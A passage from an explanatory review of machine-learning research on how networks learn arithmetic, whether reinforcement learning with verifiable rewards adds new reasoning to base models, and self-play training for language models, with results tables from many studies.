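where a and b are the inputs and k sets the speed. The network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every term equals 1. The table shows the terms for 55 + 71, with all five weighted equally for simplicity.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
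| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, the network could barely distinguish 13 from 21, but the other four frequencies separate them. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and rose slightly when they removed all the frequencies except these five.

The change inside the network was more gradual than the jump in accuracy. The circular mechanism grew while the network still relied on memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, later removed the memorised answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation in which the two solutions compete and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without such a penalty.

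Du and colleagues' network learned in the opposite order, adding before it memorised. This is partly because the tasks differed. In modular addition, a rule could replace all of the memorised answers, but Du and colleagues' network had to keep random wrong answers in some form because no rule could produce them.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda and colleagues' network as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That description seems fair for this task, since the network performs the same calculation for every pair of numbers. But the network can represent only 113 numbers, which do not include 200.

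### Addition in large language models

Large language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four of them, including the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers replaced the activity of individual neurons during a calculation and measured how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of its arithmetic.

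Most of these neurons followed partial rules. When the model calculated 226 − 68, one neuron responded because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. As a simplified example, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 140 to 160, and a third favours results ending in 8, only 158 satisfies all three.

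Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Wrong answers occurred because the relevant rules supported the correct result too weakly, not because there were too few of them. In Pythia, a model whose training snapshots are public, the rules developed gradually and did not replace an earlier method.

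Each rule applies to many calculations, so the rules are not stored sums. But they are less general than column addition, which would work on numbers of any length. This resembles what other researchers found in Othello-GPT. It may also partly reflect how these models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as one token, so its input lacks the separate digits that column addition needs.

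A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found a more orderly method in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It represents months on a circle, but it does not find the answer by rotating around that circle, as Nanda and colleagues' network would.

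The researchers tested this by copying internal activity from one question to another. Activity from "6 + 8 =" could make the model answer "February" to a question about months, and activity from the August question could make it answer 14 to an ordinary sum. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, did the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the model gave the wrong month, the correct sum was often still present in its internal activity. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, it could compute 30 but fail to convert that to the right month.

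The 28 neurons fall into groups that track the sum in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. One analysis can therefore treat a neuron that responds to even results as an isolated rule, while another treats it as part of a cycle of length 2. The two studies may partly describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. The mechanism is general enough to be used for four kinds of question, but the same model could not reliably do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

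Small networks have been a useful but imperfect guide to large ones. Nanda and colleagues' work showed researchers what to look for, and large models do use repeating cycles to represent numbers, though the cycles have different lengths and are used for ordinary addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models pretrained on language develop similar number representations, while models trained only on addition can develop different ones, depending on the training algorithm and how numbers are split into tokens. So a mechanism found in one small network may be only one of several that could have solved its task.

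The finding that memorised answers and more general procedures coexist is more likely to hold in other models, because it appears in Du and colleagues' tiny transformers, in the fine-tuned puzzle solvers and in OLMo-2. To learn how a model produced a particular answer, researchers still have to examine that model. Most of the arithmetic studies are also limited to answers given without written steps. A reasoning model can break a long sum into single digits and check the result, so it can often avoid the calculations on which these partial rules are least reliable.

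## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained on text

Reasoning models write out and check their steps largely because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which in 2025 became the first model with openly available weights to match OpenAI's o1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits DeepSeek with introducing a "zero" setting, which applies RL to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. This separates the effects of RL from those of imitation, because anything the base model gains comes from its own attempts and a checker's grading of them.

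### How the training works

One step of RLVR goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, typically 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group.
4. The procedure adjusts the weights. It makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

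The formula in the most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, and some versions of the method skip such problems.

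The procedure also limits each update by "clipping". Once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction, often 20%, the procedure stops using that attempt to change it further.

### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for one 7-billion-weight model as it trained on competition mathematics.

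| RL steps | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single try at new problems, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries fell by about five percentage points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a similar base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

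Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, attribute the crossover to RL pushing success rates towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts, and RL raises the success rate on one to 80% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average accuracy on a single try rises from 10% to 40%, while pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

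Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Other researchers call this elicitation. As further evidence, Yue and colleagues measured how much probability the base model gives to the RL-trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, the average probability per token was about as high as for the base model's more likely answers.

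An average over tokens is weak evidence here because a few decisive steps can have little effect on it. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and three of them had a probability of 1 in 1,000 each before RL made them likely. Those three tokens change the average measure by only about 2%, but the base model's chance of choosing all three is one in a billion.

A 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, however, solved more problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts. So pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. The comparison with reinforcement learning favours imitation, though, because a full solution from a much larger model contains far more information than a checker's verdict.

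Yue and colleagues also suggest why RL took AlphaGo Zero so far from its starting point and has done less for language models. There are so many possible texts that a model exploring at random would almost never earn a reward, so it needs pretraining to produce sensible attempts. But attempts that pretraining made very unlikely usually fail, and RL then makes them even rarer. AlphaGo Zero also had a search that kept finding good moves its network had underrated, while the RLVR procedure above has nothing comparable.

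### Random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

Rewarding answers at random should teach the model nothing, because right and wrong answers have the same average advantage of zero. Any systematic effect must therefore come from another part of the training procedure. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which they think amplifies what the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason by writing code, which happens to work well on these problems.

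Contamination may be a simpler explanation for the gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The prompt may matter too, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the question's format can substantially change Qwen-Math's starting score.

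*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, because another group found gains in models other than Qwen and calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them. In any case, a large improvement after RL does not by itself show that a model learned from its rewards. This is a problem for much of the research on both sides because it uses Qwen models.

### Longer training and combined skills

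Researchers who think RL can teach new skills argue that the negative results come from short training or from tasks the base model had already learned. The best-known case for longer training is ProRL (prolonged RL), a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) cite it in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* as evidence that RL can bring large gains on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models do badly on.

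A separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), explains what makes long training difficult. A model tends to settle early on a few kinds of answer, and its groups of attempts then become too similar to learn from. NVIDIA therefore penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could keep changing. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours raised its average accuracy on one try by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't by themselves contradict Yue and colleagues, because they are for single attempts and the training included many of the same kinds of puzzle.

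Invented tasks allow a cleaner test, because researchers control what the model knew beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model by imitation what various made-up functions do to a string of letters. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles every letter, applying them in that order to "cat" gives "ttaacc". After RL on combinations of functions, the model could handle combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in the RL training. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already had that task's basic skills.

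Neither next-token prediction on the same data nor RL on single functions produced any of these results. When Yuan and colleagues used RL on single functions, the model got better at single functions but still could not combine them. Yuan and colleagues think Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks on which the base model already does fairly well given many attempts.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result with a model of 1.5 billion weights. Their problems used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the numbers. Some gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers first trained the model to imitate worked solutions to problems with two to five operations. These solutions worked forwards from the start, backwards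 from the end, or in a random mixture of the two. The researchers then applied RL on either similar short problems or longer ones with six to nine operations. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

| Worked solutions | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
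| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Before RL, the model that could use both methods chose between them at random. RL taught it which method suits which kind of problem. The model that could use only the backwards method went from 38.9% to 96.0% on long problems suited to that method, but stayed at about 12% on the others. RL extended the method it already had to longer problems but did not produce the other method.

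Krishnamurthy and colleagues also gave the model chains of three to five linked problems. RL helped considerably if the worked solutions had included chains of two, but did not help otherwise. They note that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that a model with no practice at linking problems almost never solved a chain of three, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

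Other studies suggest that whether a model can combine skills depends on the kind of combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through RL mostly failed when a problem required both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by contrast, a model that wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects solved 60–70% of tasks with unseen combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. The paper's explanation is that features of a program can just be merged, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea. The model still solved almost none of the tasks that required a qualitatively new kind of solution.

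In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that a model progressed unevenly even within one task, which was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. What the model learned through RL carried over to problems with more numbers and to shapes of expression it had not seen. But it learned balanced shapes such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and it remained unreliable on those that nest to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

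*Composition-RL* (2026) also provides evidence from larger models, with 4 to 30 billion weights. It trained them on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, the smallest model reached 69% accuracy and the largest 78%, compared with 40% and 58% after RL on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than practice on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks.

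### Many small improvements

RL can make a model much more likely to solve long problems without teaching it any new step. If a problem takes eight steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it gets all eight right on 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of its attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model gets all eight right on 43% of its attempts.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on four invented systems of symbols. In one, which imitates the three rotors of an Enigma machine, each letter moves forward by the matching letter's place in the alphabet, counting A as zero, so combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by RL on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in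 eight, with an average success rate of 60%. Accuracy on the full problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, at 0.69 to 0.96.

Some Llama and Gemma models lost skills they had already mastered, since RL maximises average reward and can trade one skill for another.

A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. Their example of a practically unsolvable problem has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, which gives an overall success rate of 0.24%. A model with that rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts.

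Whether this counts as a new skill therefore depends on how many attempts we allow. The model with eight steps at 50% has a 39% chance of success in 128 attempts and a 98% chance in 1,024, so an experimenter who allowed 1,024 would conclude that it could already solve the problem. With 20 such steps, its success rate per attempt would be about one in a million, too low for this kind of experiment to detect. If RL raised the success rate of each step to 90%, the model would solve this practically unsolvable problem in 12% of attempts, using only steps it already knew. Of the three explanations of a correct answer, recombination fits this best, with RL making the steps reliable enough for the model to solve longer problems.

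The multiplication gives only a rough estimate, because steps are not independent and models can correct their mistakes. It is also unclear why practice on single operations was enough here but not in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Perhaps the model had already learned to evaluate a long expression one operation at a time.

### A few choices the base model would not make

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the choices that produce the gain in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated problems from AIME 2022 or 2023, and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised accuracy on a single try from 10.00% to 19.32%.

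The two models then wrote solutions together. At each position, both ranked the possible next tokens given the text so far. If their top choices agreed, the base model picked the next token with its usual randomness. If they disagreed, the program used the RL-trained model's top choice. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, and using the RL-trained model's choices there raised accuracy to 18.44%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RL. That share is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

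All these joint solutions began with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with that word and letting it write the rest unaided raised its accuracy to 13.23%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. A one-word prompt can't have taught the model any mathematics, so this part of the gain is clearly elicitation. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. Removing randomness doesn't fully explain this increase, because accuracy reached only 14.74% when the program used the base model's own top choice at the same positions.

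Replacing only 4% of tokens can change much of a solution, because each replacement becomes part of the text from which both models continue. The joint solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248, so each contained about 250 replacements. In one solution, the base model had added two counts to get 809 and was about to move on. The RL-trained model's replacement token, "Wait", led instead to a check for double counting, which changed the rest of the solution.

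Accuracy fell to 4.48% when Zhang and colleagues used rules to insert "Wait" where the RL-trained model often uses it, so the benefit does not come from the word itself. In the successful solutions they examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were openings or pauses. RL seems to have taught the model something about which choice suits the situation, and none of the simple rules they tried reproduced it.

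Power sampling favours whole answers that are already likely under the base model, much as a low temperature favours likely single tokens. This did not work either, giving only a small gain on the easier MATH-500 problems and no consistent gain on AIME.

The joint solutions also changed the picture at large numbers of attempts.

| AIME problems solved | One try | 16 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
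| Qwen3-4B base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Both models together | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The RL-trained model lost its lead by 256 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the two models together solved more problems than the RL-trained model alone, and probably more than the base model, although that difference could be chance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole solution gave 61.5%, which was no improvement. RL had also made the model's answers less varied, which lowered its pass@256, so that score understates how useful the model's choices were.

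Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the base model could not have produced the joint solutions. Most of their detailed tests used this one small model, although a model with 8 billion weights showed a similar pattern on AIME.

The gain does not always come from the model's written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's chain of thought at different points and checked whether its answer changed. For 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle used in training, the answer depended less on the reasoning after RLVR. For many of the puzzles, the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any reasoning, and training it to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first.

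### Problems with counting solved problems

Much of this dispute depends on pass@k, which becomes harder to interpret as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the correct answer at least once on 23% of the problems in 256 tries and on 64% in 1,024. A model that narrowed each answer to 100 candidates and guessed among them would reach 92% in 256 tries.

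Guessing favours the base model in these comparisons because its answers are more varied. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at a problem, while the RL-trained model gave 8.0. Some of the base model's recovery at large k may therefore come from lucky guesses.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 very hard problems from the school arithmetic dataset GSM8K and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of them. They also found one for five of six hard AIME problems. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests and guessing rarely works.

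There is also no natural limit to the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write any proof. So the claim that the base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only if it specifies a realistic number of attempts. In most of their tests they used at most 1,024, which is realistic for checking a model but far fewer than a long RL run makes.

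The published experiments are also small. Most of the models have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and several training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL could take a model beyond what its base model can do. We can't tell from these studies how the leading systems of late 2026 compare with their base models.

### How much pretraining a skill needs

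Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried to settle the disagreement by controlling everything a model learned. They pretrained small models, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. Then they trained the models with RL on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses.

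On problems as short as those in pretraining, RL improved accuracy on a single try but not pass@128. On longer problems, it improved pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, but only if the RL problems were slightly too hard for the model. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked well because the base model occasionally solved them, but problems with 17 to 20 were too hard to learn from. This would explain why Yue and colleagues, who used familiar kinds of mathematics and code, found no new ability, while researchers who used unfamiliar tasks did find it.

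A second experiment measured how much the model had to know beforehand. During pretraining, the model saw problems with up to 20 operations set in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems set in another kind, such as teachers in a school. RL then used both kinds equally. RL taught the model to solve longer problems of the second kind, even ones with 20 operations, when that kind made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

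The model therefore needed some experience of the basic steps in the new setting, but not long examples. This fits the LoGos results, where RL without earlier training on Go left other models below beginner level. The 1% figure is unlikely to apply to large models. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, far more than the whole literature on most subjects.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studied the same question by applying RL to copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Early copies hardly improved with either correct or random rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but little with random ones, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge but could not yet use it well. Some copies from mid-training, a stage between ordinary pretraining and RL that often uses more selective data, reached high accuracy even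 with random rewards.

Mid-training may also explain why Qwen models respond so strongly to RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite a study in which Llama models that first received extra training on structured reasoning gained about as much from RL as stronger Qwen models did. Gains that seem to come from RL may therefore depend heavily on the text the model learned to imitate shortly before.

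## Self-play for language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) with a checker still relies on people, who write the pretraining text and usually the problems. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and it outplayed the versions that began by learning from them. Some researchers think language models should also learn without human data, but they disagree about what is wrong with that data. Some think it limits what a model can learn, while others think it leaves a model stuck in a way that later RL cannot fix.

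### Human data as a ceiling

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can make a system competent at a wide range of tasks, but probably not superhuman at many of the important ones. They point out that human data are running short and cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

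Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on human judgement. If experts decide which answers are good, training cannot favour an answer the experts undervalue, a limit they call an "impenetrable ceiling". If professionals had graded AlphaGo's moves, for example, it would probably have learned not to play move 37. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on consequences instead. A teaching system, for instance, could be rewarded according to students' exam results rather than an expert's opinion of its lessons.

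"Welcome to the Era of Experience" includes a historical thought experiment. A model that learned to reason from people 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newtonian terms. The paper argues that people moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a model that only studies human thought cannot do. General relativity fits this account less well, because Einstein had very little new data to work from.

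None of this rules out starting with human data. DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then produced 100 million more through RL with a proof checker. Silver's ambitions go further, though. Physics World quotes him telling a later audience that supplying human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

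### Human data as a trap

Han and colleagues go further. They suspect that predicting human text leaves a model in a "local minimum" of reasoning, where every small change makes it worse even though a much better solution exists further away. Comparing AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero can't settle this, because the two systems differed in too many other ways, so they ran a controlled comparison on a 9-by-9 Go board. One agent learned only by self-play, while another first imitated more than 80,000 human games and then trained with self-play RL.

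They tied the second agent to what it had learned by imitation, using a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. Developers often use this penalty when they apply RL to language models. Instead of the expected reward J(θ) alone, training then maximises

J(θ) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π(a) is the agent's current probability for move a, π₀(a) is the probability it had after imitation, and β sets how tight the tie is. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as they move apart.

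Suppose a position offers an ordinary move with an average result of 0 and a better one with an average result of 0.5. Under the penalty, the agent does best by playing each move a with probability proportional to π₀(a) · e^(R(a)/β), where R(a) is the move's average result. The table shows how often it would then play the better move.

| Probability of the better move after imitation | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
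|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 100% |

The second row has the odds that AlphaGo's imitation network gave move 37. Even a loose tie would almost rule such a move out.

The agent trained from scratch won 100% of its games against the imitator without RL. Against the agent trained by imitation and then RL, it won 66% when β was 0.1 and 92% when β was 0.5. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 115 and 424 points. Han and colleagues acknowledge that both agents could play equally well with unlimited training and no penalty.

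That is a large concession, because the results then show the effect of the penalty, not of imitation itself. The paper doesn't report a result for imitation followed by RL without the penalty, which is the most important comparison for the trap argument. AlphaGo Master's results suggest that such an agent would do well.

Han and colleagues reply that language models generally need the tie, because a model free to drift starts to produce gibberish that still earns a high reward. This is a fair point, but developers can loosen the tie as training goes on, as NVIDIA did in its long RL runs.

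### The orthogonality test

Han and colleagues also tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen 1.5B. The model had to pick which of four vectors is orthogonal to a given one, meaning the products of their matching coordinates add up to zero. For example, [−2, −1, 0] is orthogonal to [0, 0, 2].

| Training | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 88% | 89% |
| Imitation of answers, then RL | 100% | 80% |
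| RL only | 94% | 93% |

Imitation made the model worse on new questions, and RL did not fix this. The model had learned to answer immediately, so during RL it wrote no intermediate steps for the reward to reinforce.

The gap between 93% and 80% is probably real, although there were only 100 test questions. But the model went through the same 100 training questions 100 times, imitating answers that showed no working. LoGos, the Go-playing language model, also did much worse after imitating bare moves than after imitating written analyses. The test is therefore good evidence against training a model repeatedly on bare answers. It provides little evidence about pretraining on human text in general, since the model that did best was also pretrained this way.

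### Why self-play is harder with text

An untrained Go program wins about half its games against a copy of itself, because every game has a winner, so it gets useful rewards from the start of training. An untrained language model doesn't get useful rewards, because it would almost never write a correct answer by chance. A Go program has at most 82 choices per move on a 9-by-9 board, while Han and colleagues put the vocabulary of natural language at roughly 40,000 tokens. A model choosing tokens at random from that vocabulary would write a particular ten-token answer once in about 10⁴⁶ attempts. Every attempt in a realistic training run would fail, which would leave RL nothing to reinforce.

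Go also has exact rules and a definite result that is easy to check. Silver and Sutton accept that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. A Go program can also play against a copy of itself, which is an opponent of the right strength. Answering questions has no natural opponent, so researchers have to decide what the second player does.

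For these reasons Han and colleagues propose starting RL on artificial tasks that use few symbols, rather than on random English. Once the model has learned basic reasoning there, they would gradually enlarge the vocabulary. They admit that badly chosen tasks could limit a model as much as human text does. Most other researchers have kept the pretrained model and looked for a game it can play with itself.

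### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one pretrained model both sets programming problems and solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might add up the squares of the numbers in a list, with [1, 2, 3] as the input and 14 as the output. The solver may have to work out the output, find an input that gives 14, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code and checks the answer.

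The solver earns a reward for being right. The problem-setter's reward depends on the solver's success rate s over several attempts:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The problem-setter earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, 0.125 if it succeeds seven times, and nothing if it always or never succeeds. This steers the model towards setting problems that it can barely solve.

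Zhao and colleagues started self-play with a single program that returns its input. Training Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems it generated raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 27.5% to 38.4%. A version with extra pretraining on code started lower, at 23.9%, and ended higher, at 39.1%.

Training on self-made problems matched training on human ones overall, but not in mathematics, the subject the human problems covered. The coding version averaged 50.4% across mathematics and coding, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model of its size, which was trained by RL on 57,000 curated questions. In mathematics alone, that earlier model did better than the coding version, scoring 41.6%, and another model trained on curated questions reached 45.8%.

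Qwen models sometimes improve a great deal even with random rewards, so results from other models matter. Self-play raised Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score only from 3.4% to 6.8%, while RL on human-written problems raised it to 7.2%. The effect of self-play seems to depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

Running Python code cannot show whether an essay or a piece of advice is good. For such tasks, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. A pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights played both the Challenger, which wrote instructions, and the Solver, which followed them. The Solver received the reward model's score as its reward, and the Challenger received a higher reward when that score was low.

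GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons, almost the same as the 40.9% for ordinary RL on an existing set of instructions. Many comparisons end in a tie, so the original model wins only a third of them against itself. When Kuba and colleagues started self-play from the model already trained with ordinary RL, its win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1%.

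In some runs, the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most questions in Python, because those answers scored well whether or not they were helpful. The researchers reduced the problem by having a reference copy of the model score the quality of each exchange and adding that score to both roles' rewards.

### Practice at games

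A game supplies an opponent and an unambiguous reward, and its rules contain no school mathematics. If playing it still improves a model's mathematics, the model must have gained a more general skill or become better at using what it already knew. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) took pretrained models and trained them further on noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker and a simple trading game. One model played both sides, and its only reward was the result of the game.

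They also trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores on eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
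| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation in every comparison, but the large gains were all in base models. The two models already trained to follow instructions or reason at length gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Playing noughts and crosses cannot have taught the models algebra, so the base models must have become better at using mathematics from their training text.

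Some of that improvement may be basic. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing random moves won 24.5%. After self-play on all three games, the Qwen model won 59.5% of its matches across those games and three new ones. A model with ordinary instruction training averaged 57.6%.

Liu and colleagues found that the results of training depended on the opponent. Training against random moves made the model collapse. Training against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised the learner's win rate from zero to 62.5%, but progress levelled off once the learner had found strategies that beat it. In self-play, the model won 51–52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the opponent kept getting harder as the model improved.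 A model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its earlier self, so the model's rising scores on the eight tests are better evidence of improvement.

Training on games can also help without self-play. *Play to Generalize* (2025) used RL on visual games to train a pretrained model that handles images and text, and the model's reasoning improved on mathematics and on questions from many other subjects. The model played alone, with no opponent to improve alongside it. The design of the prompts and rewards was critical.

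In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL on a wider range of games, 100 in all, drawn in text characters. They then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated problems. It scored 63.48%, more than copies trained by RL on mathematics or code. However, many Reasoning Gym problems are puzzles, so they may have more in common with the games than with the mathematics and code.

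### Self-play from random weights

All of these models were trained on a large part of the internet before any self-play. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started instead with two small transformers with random weights. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner tries to predict the programs' output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

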